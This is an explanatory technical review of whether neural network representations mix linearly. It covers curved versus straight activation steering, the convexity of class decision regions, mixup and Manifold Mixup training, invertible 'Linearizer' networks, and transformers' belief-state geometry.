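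### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced points along the output curve, for example from Thursday through Friday and Saturday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. They started the search from a straight line and let it change 32 of the 64 principal components.

The paths it found had moved toward the activation curve. The researchers scored how closely each path followed the curve using a version of R²:

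| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This result supports the claim that natural outputs are easiest to produce near natural activations more strongly than the distance correlations do, because the search started on the straight line and left it. But activations off the curve can produce natural outputs too. In three of the tasks, very long activations also matched the outputs, so the researchers penalized unusual length to keep the search away from them.

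### Grids of words and a blurred car

Activation manifolds can form within a single prompt. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words through it. The activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Depending on the direction, moving along the sheet changed either the predicted row or the predicted column and left the other almost unchanged. Moving in a straight line instead again made the predictions jump.

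They also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simple video game in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. The network's encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the car's position traces a curve in that space. The curve folds back on itself, so distant positions can have nearby representations. Straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the output curve. When they moved in a straight line between two positions, the images showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination. When they followed the curve instead, the car drove smoothly up the hill.

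The blur is evidence against naturalness but not necessarily against mixing. If the network's images mixed exactly, the halfway image would show two half-strength cars, just as averaging the pixels of two lines in the first section produced two faint lines. The jump at the end is harder to reconcile with mixing, because one car should then fade gradually as the other appears.

A reverse search in this network, like the one for Llama, came even closer to the activation curve, but this was almost inevitable. The "output" in that test was a distribution over positions, not the image. The researchers computed it from the distances between the activation and points on the activation curve, so an activation could match a natural output only by lying near the curve.

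### Halfway between two bell curves

Sarfati and colleagues studied a family of representations whose outputs are whole distributions. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a comma-separated list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that generated the list. The model has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read the whole predicted distribution from one output. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

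They then took activations for lists with a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. They hoped for a predicted mean of 500 and standard deviation of 100, but the standard deviation was large by the time the mean reached 500. A path that followed the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

They describe the edited activations as last-layer representations, and in their notation only the normalization step and the final matrix follow this layer. The logits should therefore mix almost exactly, apart from rescaling by the normalization. In the earlier calculation for two ideal bell curves, mixing logits kept the standard deviation at 100, while mixing probabilities raised it to about 224. But their result looks at first more like probability mixing, which this part of the network can't normally perform.

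The likely explanation is that the model's predictions are not ideal bell curves. In an ideal curve with mean 300, the number 700 is about 3,000 times less likely than 300, and 900 is about 66 million times less likely. A real model probably gives such numbers a little more probability than that. Suppose a small share of each prediction is spread evenly over all the numbers from 0 to 999. This hardly changes the original curves, but it greatly widens their logit mixture:

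| Share spread evenly | Deviation of each original | Deviation of the logit mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 101 | about 145 |
| 2% | 111 | about 210 |

The widening has the same cause as the surge of unrelated tokens. Near 300, one of the two predicted probabilities is very low, and the geometric mean depends heavily on how low it is. A wide prediction is therefore compatible with exact logit mixing. Its shape could distinguish logit mixing from probability mixing, because probability mixing produces two humps with a dip at 500, while each logit mixture in this table has a single peak at 500.

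The model can also produce wide predictions naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. An ideal observer who had seen equally many numbers from both halves and assumed they all came from one bell curve would predict a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. If the straight line passes near the states the model enters after a switch, the outputs along it resemble natural responses to conflicting evidence, although not to the evidence the researchers wanted to imitate.

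The researchers also trained linear probes to tell the means apart, which were 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last. Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 still distorted the predictions. As in the helix, a straight direction was enough to read the mean but not to change it cleanly. A path that blended neighboring probes did better, but only between about 300 and 500.

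Their data also bear on the proposal that a representation is a sum of separate mixtures. They fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, added the two displacements, and compared the sums with the model's activations for each combination of mean and standard deviation. The sums didn't match, so this model's representations of the two quantities are not simply additive.

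### When curved paths help

If straight paths fail because of curvature, curved paths should lose their advantage where the family is nearly flat. In 2026, three groups published results relevant to this prediction.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, gave three language models about 2,000 personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. They connected similar personas in a network and, for each pair, divided the length of the shortest route through the network by the straight-line distance. For the quarter of pairs with the highest ratio, curved paths made the intermediate personas more consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity between a persona's replies rose from 0.58 to 0.72. For the quarter with the lowest ratio, all the methods performed about equally well.

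The curvature explanation predicts this, but the ratio doesn't measure curvature alone. The researchers' distance measure gives more weight to directions in which personas rarely differ, and a route through scattered points will zigzag even in a flat space. Consistency also measures naturalness rather than mixing, because a true blend of a shy persona and an aggressive one would be inconsistent too.

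Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, first controlled the curvature by using artificial data on patches of a sphere. Straight and curved steering performed similarly at low curvature, but straight steering became much worse at high curvature. However, they increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere, so a step of fixed length moved the point farther relative to the sphere's size. Some of straight steering's worse performance may therefore come from overshooting, which isn't a problem for mixtures because they never go past their endpoints.

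They then steered two small language models toward eight traits and measured how strongly each trait appeared. Curved steering had the stronger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, straight steering had the stronger effect in five, and one was a tie. In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But straight steering raised the same model's rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for curved steering. These scores measure how strong the effect was, and a strong effect can be unnatural.

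The third group repeated Wurgaft and colleagues' four tasks and found almost no difference between the paths. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and restricted both the straight and the curved path to the same 64 principal components. Their naturalness scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so only the differences within each row matter:

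| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 |

Straight paths were slightly more natural than curved ones for months and ages, but neither kind steered the model well. At the end of the weekday paths, the intended day was the model's top prediction only 29% of the time, and its average probability was 5%. Edits that barely work will produce similar outputs whether the path is straight or curved.

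The prompts may explain why the edits worked for Wurgaft and colleagues but not here. Oozeer and colleagues worded each of the 49 weekday questions in 21 ways. The 64 main directions of variation among these 1,029 prompts may mostly reflect differences in wording and leave out part of what determines the answer.

Their own method replaces all 4,096 numbers of the activation and learns its path from differences between outputs. It made the intended day the top prediction 76% of the time. Its paths were 12 times more natural than those of the better of the other two methods for weekdays and 2.4 times for months, but less natural for letters and ages. They point out that the comparison is unequal, because their method edits far more of the activation. Running the straight and curved paths on the full vector as well would separate the effect of a path's shape from that of how much it replaces.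 They leave that test to later work.

### What remains of the linear view

Straight-line steering is appealing largely because of the *linear representation hypothesis*. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues popularized the term by proposing that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists considerable support for a weaker version in which many but not all features are linear. Linear probes work for many concepts and models, adding a single direction often changes behavior as intended, and sparse autoencoders find many directions useful for steering. The review concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

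Linear features can produce curved arrangements. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles, such as the one formed by the months, can emerge when a network compresses many linear features. Months that occur in similar contexts end up with similar directions, which places them in order around a circle. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) rebuilt curved arrangements from small sets of sparse-autoencoder features, using eight for a family of colors. There the curve came from which features were active together, not from similarities between their directions.

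Under this defense, a linear account also predicts that a straight line from "Monday" to "Thursday" will skip "Tuesday". If each day has its own direction, the midpoint contains Monday and Thursday at half strength and no extra Tuesday. Moving *through* the week requires raising and lowering the features for the days in between, which traces a curve even though every feature is linear.

The defense has limits. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* accepts that features that encode a value, such as a quantity, may not be linear in the strict sense, where doubling a feature doubles its representation. Even if every feature is linear in the activations, the later layers' response to a half-strength "Monday" may not be half their response to a full one.

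## Whether the regions belonging to each class are convex

A network may classify every mixture of two 4s as a 4 even where their scores don't mix in the same proportions, and for some purposes that is enough. A class's *decision region* is the set of representations that the network assigns to that class. The region is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members.

Convexity is a weaker property than mixing because it depends only on which score is highest. Suppose a representation is a single number h, and the score for a 4 exceeds the score for a 9 by 0.5 + 3.5h². Images at h = −1 and h = 1 both have a lead of 4, which gives a 4 a probability of 98% if we ignore the other digits. Mixing predicts the same lead at the midpoint, but the actual lead there is 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. The network still predicts a 4 all along the line between the two images, even though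 mixing fails.

If the logits mix exactly, the decision regions must be convex, so a region that isn't convex proves that mixing fails. Such a region also sets a minimum on the error. For example, if two 4s each have a lead of 4 and the network classifies their midpoint as a 9, mixing overestimates the midpoint's lead by more than 4.

### Two cases where convexity is guaranteed

At the last hidden layer, an affine readout makes every decision region convex. Suppose class k has the highest score at both x and x′. Its lead over any other class is an affine function of the representation, so its lead at the mixture wx + (1 − w)x′ is

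w · (lead at x) + (1 − w) · (lead at x′).

Both leads are positive, so their weighted average is too. Softmax doesn't change which score is highest.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only representations from a single network. Separately trained networks have different readouts, so if we average a representation of a 4 from each of two networks, neither network is guaranteed to classify the result as a 4.

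Classifying by the nearest prototype also gives convex regions. The squared distance from x to a prototype p is

‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x · p + ‖p‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of 2x · p − ‖p‖². This score is affine in x, so the same proof applies.

The regions can remain convex even when a final RMSNorm prevents the logits from mixing exactly. RMSNorm divides a vector by a single positive number, which doesn't change the order of the logits if no bias follows. The final residual-stream vectors for which such a language model ranks "Paris" first therefore form a convex region.

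None of this requires training, so convex regions at the last layer don't show that a network has learned anything. Earlier layers are more informative because nothing guarantees convexity there. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a ReLU network's decision region in input space as a union of polyhedra, possibly in separate pieces. *Neural Expansion* (2026) followed straight lines between training and test images of the same handwritten digit. The network predicted that digit all the way along some lines, but its prediction changed several times along others.

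### From human concepts to hidden layers

Interest in convex regions comes partly from cognitive science. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts are convex regions of a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as color, weight and size. *Spaces in the Brain* gives colors, tastes and vowels as examples of categories that are usually convex. One argument for this proposal is that convex concepts are easier to learn. If the concept of red is convex, every shade between two red shades is also red, so a few examples cover a large region.

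*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* connects convexity with prototype theory, which is based on the finding that people consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as robins among birds. A convex region has a center that can serve as its prototype, and assigning each object to its nearest prototype produces convex regions, as shown above.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019) did an early study of related geometry, *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*. They trained networks with four layers of 1,024 neurons on four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed the hull of each class's representations at every layer. They were surprised to find that no representation lay in the hull of another class.

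But no representation lay in the hull of the other members of its own class either. We would expect both results from the number of dimensions, since hulls in high-dimensional spaces contain almost no new points.

The result also doesn't rule out overlapping hulls. If class A occupies two opposite corners of a square and class B the other two, no corner lies in the other class's hull, but the hulls cross at the center. The center is a mixture of two A's and also of two B's, so the two decision regions can't both be convex. Jia and colleagues recognized that hulls might overlap but considered checking for this computationally infeasible. Measuring the volume of an overlap is very hard, but checking whether two hulls meet only requires finding their closest points, which is the same kind of search SimplEx performs.

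Checking whether the digits' convex hulls were separate would have been informative about the network, because separation would be very unlikely by chance. MNIST has about 5,500 training images per digit. If we pooled the images of two digits and split them at random into two equal groups, the groups' hulls would almost certainly overlap in 1,024 dimensions.

Distances to the hulls were more useful than whether a point lay inside them. Assigning each MNIST test image to the class with the nearest hull in the first hidden layer was 98.3% accurate, compared with 94.8% for the network itself. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 52.2% and 46.6%, though both are low for that dataset.

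### Straight lines and paths through the data

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced two scores that measure how close a region is to being convex. *Nature Communications* published the final version in 2025.

The *Euclidean convexity score* tests mixtures directly:

1. Sample pairs of inputs that the model assigns to the same class.
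2. At a chosen layer, take ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two representations.
3. Run the rest of the network from each point and record the share of points that it assigns to the same class.
4. Average the shares over all pairs.

The *graph convexity score* instead uses paths through the data. It connects each input's representation to its ten nearest neighbors and finds the shortest path in the resulting graph between two members of a class. The pair's score is the share of intermediate points on that path that belong to the class. Direct neighbors score 100%, and pairs with no path between them score zero.

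The shortest path may be curved, so the graph score can be high where straight-line mixing fails. Suppose class A lies along a circle of radius 1, class B forms a small cluster at its center, and the readout assigns everything within 0.5 of the center to B. With enough examples, every point's ten nearest neighbors belong to its own class. Paths between members of A run around the circle, so the graph score is 100%, even though a straight line between opposite members of A passes through the region assigned to B.

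A straight line between two members of A can pass through B's region. For a third of random pairs, the midpoint is within 0.5 of the center, so the readout assigns it to B. The Euclidean score is still about 87%, because most lines never enter B's region and the others have at most half their length there. So a high Euclidean score doesn't mean that nearly all lines stay within the class.

The two paths can differ in large models too, as Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2.

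The graph score can also be low for a convex region. If members of a class form two distant groups, the shortest path between them may run through another class, or there may be no path.

### Convexity before and after fine-tuning

Tětková and colleagues tested five models that had learned from unlabeled data. To assign classes before fine-tuning, they trained only a linear classifier on the frozen last layer. They then fine-tuned each model on the labels and measured it again. As a baseline for the graph score, they shuffled the class labels:

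| Data | Model | Classes | Graph score, shuffled labels | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% | 47%, 84% |
| Wrist-sensor recordings of activity | Convolutional network | 4 | 25% | 72%, 77% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 64%, 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 60%, 69% |
| Blood-cell images | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 85%, 93.5% |

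All the graph scores were well above these baselines, and fine-tuning generally raised both kinds of score. For the blood cells, the graph score leveled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. Before fine-tuning, the activity model's Euclidean score rose from about 80% at the first layer measured to 100% at the last. In the text model, the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the graph score stayed roughly constant.

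Some of the rise in the Euclidean score is inevitable, because the score must reach 100% at the last layer. The shuffled labels don't show how an untrained network would score. Janiak and colleagues found that language models with random weights responded almost linearly to mixtures of two activations, so untrained networks may have nearly convex regions too. Comparing trained and untrained networks would separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

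Training can also make the regions more convex while making the network's outputs track mixtures less closely. If the scores become nearly constant within each class and change sharply at the border, mixtures of examples from the same class keep their label, but the scores for mixtures of different classes jump instead of changing gradually.

### A weak link with later accuracy

Tětková and colleagues also tested whether classes whose regions were more convex before fine-tuning were easier to learn. The correlation with *recall*, the share of a class's examples that the fine-tuned model recognized, was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score (both ± 0.06). The graph score therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in recall, and the Euclidean score for about 6%. The two scores correlated at 0.57 with each other.

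The published version's *Supplementary Materials* break the result down by data type. They fit a straight line to each set of classes, using the graph score at the last layer:

| Data | Classes | Variation in recall explained |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 7% |
| Activity | 4 | 69% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 12% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 18% |

We can conclude little from the small sets, because a line fitted to four unrelated points explains 33% of the variation on average, and a line fitted to eight explains 14%. For the spoken digits, the fine-tuned model was almost perfect, so there was hardly any variation to explain.

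Combining all the data types, with only 50 of the image classes, raised the figure to 27%. But scores depend on the number of classes, so the researchers advise against comparing them directly across data types. Part of the combined result may reflect differences between the datasets.

The photographs provide the best evidence, but they can't show that convexity helps a model learn, because a class that looks unlike any other is likely to have both a more convex region and a higher recall. The number of images assigned to a class also affects its score. The supplement does show that convexity predicted accuracy better than three estimates of *intrinsic dimension*, the number of quantities needed to describe a class's representations. For the image classes, the correlation was 0.265 for convexity, averaged over all layers, and at most 0.083 for intrinsic dimension.

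A stricter comparison would account for each class's accuracy before fine-tuning. If convexity doesn't predict which of two classes with equal initial accuracy will improve more, it adds little to what the linear classifier already shows. In the university's announcement of the study, *peeking inside ai brains machines learn like us*, Jensen (2025) states that models learn a task better the more convex their regions are, but the data support only a modest tendency among classes.

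### Words, speakers and human categories

Fine-tuning the same model for different tasks gives better evidence that training shapes these regions. In *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models*, Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen (2024) fine-tuned each of seven speech models to recognize either 35 spoken words or 388 speakers, using recordings from the same collection. They computed graph convexity from the true labels rather than the models' predictions.

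Training on words raised the graph score for words to nearly 100% in the later layers of the accurate models, while the score for speakers fell drastically. Training on speakers had the opposite effect. So one concept can form coherent regions in a layer that is poorly organized for another, even when both describe the same recordings.

They also used the scores to decide how many layers to keep before fine-tuning. For word recognition, they cut 12-layer models to eight layers and 24-layer models to 15, which reduced accuracy by only 0.25% on average. But 12-layer models cut to four or six layers still reached 96–98% accuracy, so this test provides little evidence about how well convexity identifies the best place to cut.

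Human categories offer another test, because a network need not have learned them as classes. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories of objects in three families of image models. The models had either been through pretraining only or also through fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes. The scores for the smaller model in each family were as follows, where chance is about 4%:

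| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | 13.6% | 40.9% | 56.5% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 13.4% | 41.5% | 72.5% |
| BEiT, pretrained | 14.3% | 39.6% | 20.5% |
| BEiT, fine-tuned | 15.4% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| data2vec, pretrained | 19.3% | 37.2% | 40.2% |
| data2vec, fine-tuned | 20.7% | 51.0% | 66.3% |

Before fine-tuning, BEiT's convexity score falls in its later layers. The researchers suggest that, because BEiT learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, its later layers turn abstract concepts back into details. Broad concepts are therefore not always most convex in the last layer.

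They compared these scores with how often the models agreed with people about which of three pictures was the odd one out. To get a model's answer, they paired the two pictures with the most similar representations and took the third. Random guessing would agree with people 33% of the time, and people agreed with one another 67% of the time.

In the first half of the networks, the correlation between convexity and agreement with people was 0.91 across layers and models. Both increase with depth there, which could produce a high correlation even if neither affects the other. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for pretrained models and −0.54 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning raised the last layer's convexity by 27 percentage points on average. Agreement with people rose in some models and fell in others, and its average barely changed.

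For the first, middle and last layers, the researchers also learned an affine transformation that made the similarities between representations match human judgments more closely. In the last layer of the pretrained models, agreement rose by 13.7 points and graph convexity by 3.1. In the fine-tuned models, agreement rose by 14.1 points, but convexity fell by 2.5 on average and by 8.1 in the larger BEiT model.

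An invertible affine transformation turns every mixture into the same mixture of the transformed points, so it can't change which mixtures belong to a class. But it can change distances, and therefore which points are neighbors and which paths are shortest. So if the learned transformations were invertible, the Euclidean convexity of the regions stayed the same even though the graph scores changed by several points.

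## Training and designs that make mixing hold

Ordinary training does not directly reward a network for preserving mixtures before its last layer, and in language models it makes mixing fail more sharply. Developers can instead train a network on mixtures or build linearity into its architecture. In some prediction tasks, the correct answer is itself a mixture, and a network may also learn to represent it as one.

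### Training on blended inputs

*Mixup*, the training method from the first section, blends pairs of training examples. From two images xᵢ and xⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, Zhang and colleagues form

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a blend is 70% a 4 and 30% a 9, the network should give 4 a probability of 70% and 9 a probability of 30%.

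Mixup therefore trains a network to mix probabilities, which conflicts with mixing logits. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the logit is an affine function of a single input x. A quarter of the labels are positive at x = −1 and three quarters at x = 1. Ordinary training fits both proportions exactly with the logit x · log 3. At x = 0.5, however, the blended labels average 62.5%, while the model predicts 63.4%. A slightly flatter curve has a lower mixup loss than the ordinary solution.

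The gap between mixing logits and mixing probabilities is much larger for confident models, as in the earlier example, where mixing logits gave 91% and mixing probabilities gave about 75%. A deep network can close this gap because the layers between the mixed representation and the softmax can make the logits vary nonlinearly with the mixing weight.

In 2017, mixup reduced a ResNet-18's error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also made networks less likely to memorize wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the final test error was 45% with ordinary training and 13% with mixup.

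These gains may not all come from linear behavior between examples. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered examples with random noise added. If an image keeps a share λ of each blend, the average blend over all possible partners is that image moved toward the average training image, with its label moved toward the average label. This shrinkage toward the average and the noise could each help a network generalize.

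Zhang and colleagues found no further gain from blending three or more examples, so mixup normally uses pairs. Training on pairs does not test larger mixtures. Suppose the output at a mixture of three references is the correct mixture plus an error of 27w₁w₂w₃, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the mixture weights. The error is zero for any blend of two references, because the third weight is zero, but it is 1 when all three are mixed equally. SimplEx typically needs about five references, so accurate outputs on pairs would not guarantee good explanations.

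### Blending hidden representations

Blending pixels can give the same input contradictory labels. In the earlier example of two classes at opposite corners of a square, mixup trains the network to assign the center entirely to one class and also entirely to the other. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimize the ordinary training loss, although mixup does minimize that loss under mild conditions.

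Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, blended hidden representations instead, so that training can move the points until the demands agree. For each batch, they pick a layer k at random, run two sets of examples up to that layer, blend the representations, and run the rest of the network on the result. If gₖ is the part of the network before the blend and lₖ the part after it, training minimizes the average of

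D( lₖ(λgₖ(x) + (1 − λ)gₖ(x′)), λy + (1 − λ)y′ ),

where D measures the mismatch between the output and the blended label. The updates change the layers on both sides of the blend. When the network labels the original examples correctly, this loss is a direct penalty for violating the mixing property for probabilities.

Verma and colleagues prove that the loss can reach zero if the hidden layer has at least d − 1 dimensions, where d is the number of classes, and the parts of the network on either side can compute any function. This many dimensions are enough because the d labels are the corners of a shape that fits in d − 1 dimensions. Three labels, for example, form a triangle, which fits in two dimensions, and ten labels need nine. The network can send all examples of each class to that class's corner in a copy of this shape, and an affine readout then gives each blend exactly the right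 label.

The proof gives an affine solution but doesn't rule out others. With three classes, adding the error term 27w₁w₂w₃ to that solution would still leave the loss at zero.

A second result concerns *flattening*, a reduction in the number of directions in which a class's representations vary. If the hidden layer has D dimensions and there are d classes, each class can occupy a subspace of D − d + 1 dimensions. For a wide layer, this formula lets each class vary in most directions, which contradicts Verma and colleagues' conclusion that most directions will be empty within a class. With 50 dimensions and ten digits, for example, each digit can still vary in 41 directions. Each digit must collapse to a point only if the layer has nine dimensions.

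They also measured flattening in networks trained on MNIST, using singular values, which describe how far a class's representations extend in each direction:

| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others | Others divided by largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.7 | 78.7 | 1.5 |
| Weight decay | 33.8 | 73.4 | 2.2 |
| Dropout | 28.8 | 77.5 | 2.7 |
| Mixup on inputs | 33.5 | 66.9 | 2.0 |
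| Manifold Mixup | 31.7 | 41.0 | 1.3 |

They emphasize the sum of the others, which Manifold Mixup nearly halved. But a network can shrink all its hidden values and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate, so the ratio in the last column is a better measure of shape. By that measure, Manifold Mixup's classes were the flattest, but only slightly flatter than the baseline's.

Classes can also flatten without any blending. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho observed in 2020. In this collapse, an ordinary classifier's last-layer representations of each class line up with that class's readout vector, and the class means end up equally long and equally spaced. So flattening doesn't show that a network handles the points between classes correctly.

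Even perfect mixup training on inputs wouldn't space the blends evenly in the last hidden layer. With two classes, mixup trains the network to give each class a probability equal to its share of the blend. Probabilities of 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% correspond to log-odds of 0, 0.85, 2.2 and 4.6. The log-odds are an affine function of the last hidden representation, so equal steps in the blend require unequal steps in that representation.

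Manifold Mixup improved accuracy. A ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 was 4.8% without mixup, 3.8% with mixup on inputs and 3.0% with Manifold Mixup. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 24.0%, 22.1% and 20.3%. But these errors were measured on ordinary images, so they don't show whether mixing holds. Testing that would require blending the representations of new images and comparing the resulting output with the same blend of the images' separate outputs.

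### A linear map between two invertible networks

Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, make mixing exact by design. Their *Linearizer* places a matrix A between two invertible networks, which we can call s and t:

f(x) = t⁻¹(A s(x)).

They then redefine addition and scaling for the inputs:

x₁ ⊕ x₂ = s⁻¹(s(x₁) + s(x₂)) and w ⊙ x = s⁻¹(w · s(x)).

For the outputs, the same definitions apply with t in place of s. A mixture of two inputs in this new sense is s⁻¹(w · s(x₁) + (1 − w) · s(x₂)). When we apply f, the s cancels the s⁻¹, and the matrix preserves the weighted sum:

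t⁻¹(w · A s(x₁) + (1 − w) · A s(x₂)).

Since A s(x) equals t(f(x)), this is the redefined mixture of the two outputs, with the same weights. The result is exact no matter how deep s and t are.

It doesn't apply to ordinary averages. Suppose the inputs are positive numbers, s and t are both the logarithm, and A multiplies by 2. Then f(x) = x². Take the inputs 1 and 4, whose outputs are 1 and 16:

| Half-and-half mixture | Of the inputs | f at that mixture | Of the outputs |
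|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 2.5 | 6.25 | 8.5 |
| Redefined mixture | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, the redefined mixture is the geometric mean. A doctor who read the weights as shares of an ordinary average would wrongly expect 8.5. If t leaves its input unchanged, the outputs mix in the ordinary way, but then f(x) = A s(x), which is just a network with a linear last layer.

This kind of linearity is also easy to obtain. Any invertible function f is linear in the new sense, because we can set s = f and make A and t identity maps. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that if s and t are separate, they can absorb almost everything about A except its rank. The design becomes more restrictive and more useful when several matrices share the same two networks.

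The researchers use this to generate images from noise. The usual method applies a network many times, moving a little closer to an image each time. In a Linearizer with s = t, every step is a matrix multiplication between s and s⁻¹, so all the steps can be combined into one matrix. They scored the images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. A hundred separate steps scored 127, the same steps combined into one matrix scored 131, and a single ordinary step scored 405. The combined matrix therefore nearly matches the quality of the separate steps, although the researchers say that their image quality is not yet competitive and that invertible networks are harder to train than standard ones.

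Invertibility also makes explanation by examples harder. The digit classifier discards most of an image's detail when it reduces 784 pixels to 50 numbers. An invertible network can't discard anything, so s(x) would normally have 784 numbers too, and a corpus would have to match all of them.

### Tasks whose correct answer is a mixture

Suppose a source of text has two hidden states. In state 1 the next token is A with probability 90% and B otherwise, and in state 2 it is A with probability 20%. A reader who can't see the state can only form a *belief*, a probability for each state. The best prediction averages over the belief:

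P(A) = 0.9 · P(state 1) + 0.2 · P(state 2).

A reader who is certain of state 1 should predict A with 90% probability, and one who is undecided should predict it with 55%. A reader halfway between these beliefs gives state 1 a probability of 75%, and the formula gives A a probability of 72.5%, which is halfway between the two predictions. Beliefs about three states fill a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one state, and every belief is a mixture of the corners.

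Updating beliefs changes the mixing weights. If the next token is A, Bayes' rule raises the undecided reader's belief in state 1 from 50% to 82% and leaves the certain reader's at 100%. These average 91%, but the reader who started at 75%, midway between them, moves to 93%. Mixing holds for the next token, but further text shifts the weights toward whichever belief predicted that text better.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a network learns such beliefs from the tokens alone. They trained a small transformer on text from a three-state source called Mess3. They computed the correct belief for every possible input and fitted an affine map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the three probabilities. The correct beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and the fitted map reproduced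 it with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The fit improved during training and held on inputs not used to fit the map. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

In a five-state source, many beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. For this source, no single layer contained the full belief, but all the layers together did. A network can drop distinctions before the last layer if they don't affect the next token. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear representation, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without one.

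*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extended the finding, reporting linear belief geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used a more realistic source, a language model writing ordinary prose steered by a hidden variable with eight states. A small transformer trained on this text encoded the correct belief with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped between states at random scored 0.41, so most of the fit came from recognizing the states rather than from learning how they follow one another.

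When several hidden variables evolve independently, transformers tend to store a separate belief about each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data generated by five such variables. A joint belief about all five would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 10. In the trained transformers, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations.

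Representing beliefs separately limits mixing. Suppose one context implies that two switches are both on and another that both are off. In an equal mixture of the joint beliefs, the switches always match. If the beliefs about each switch are mixed separately, each switch has a 50% chance of being on, and all four combinations get 25%. The *king* and *woman* example had the same result.

### Why a readable belief is not enough

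An affine map preserves mixtures, so the belief it decodes at the midpoint between two activations is always the average of the beliefs it decodes from each. This is true whether or not the network uses those beliefs, so only the network's output can show whether mixing works.

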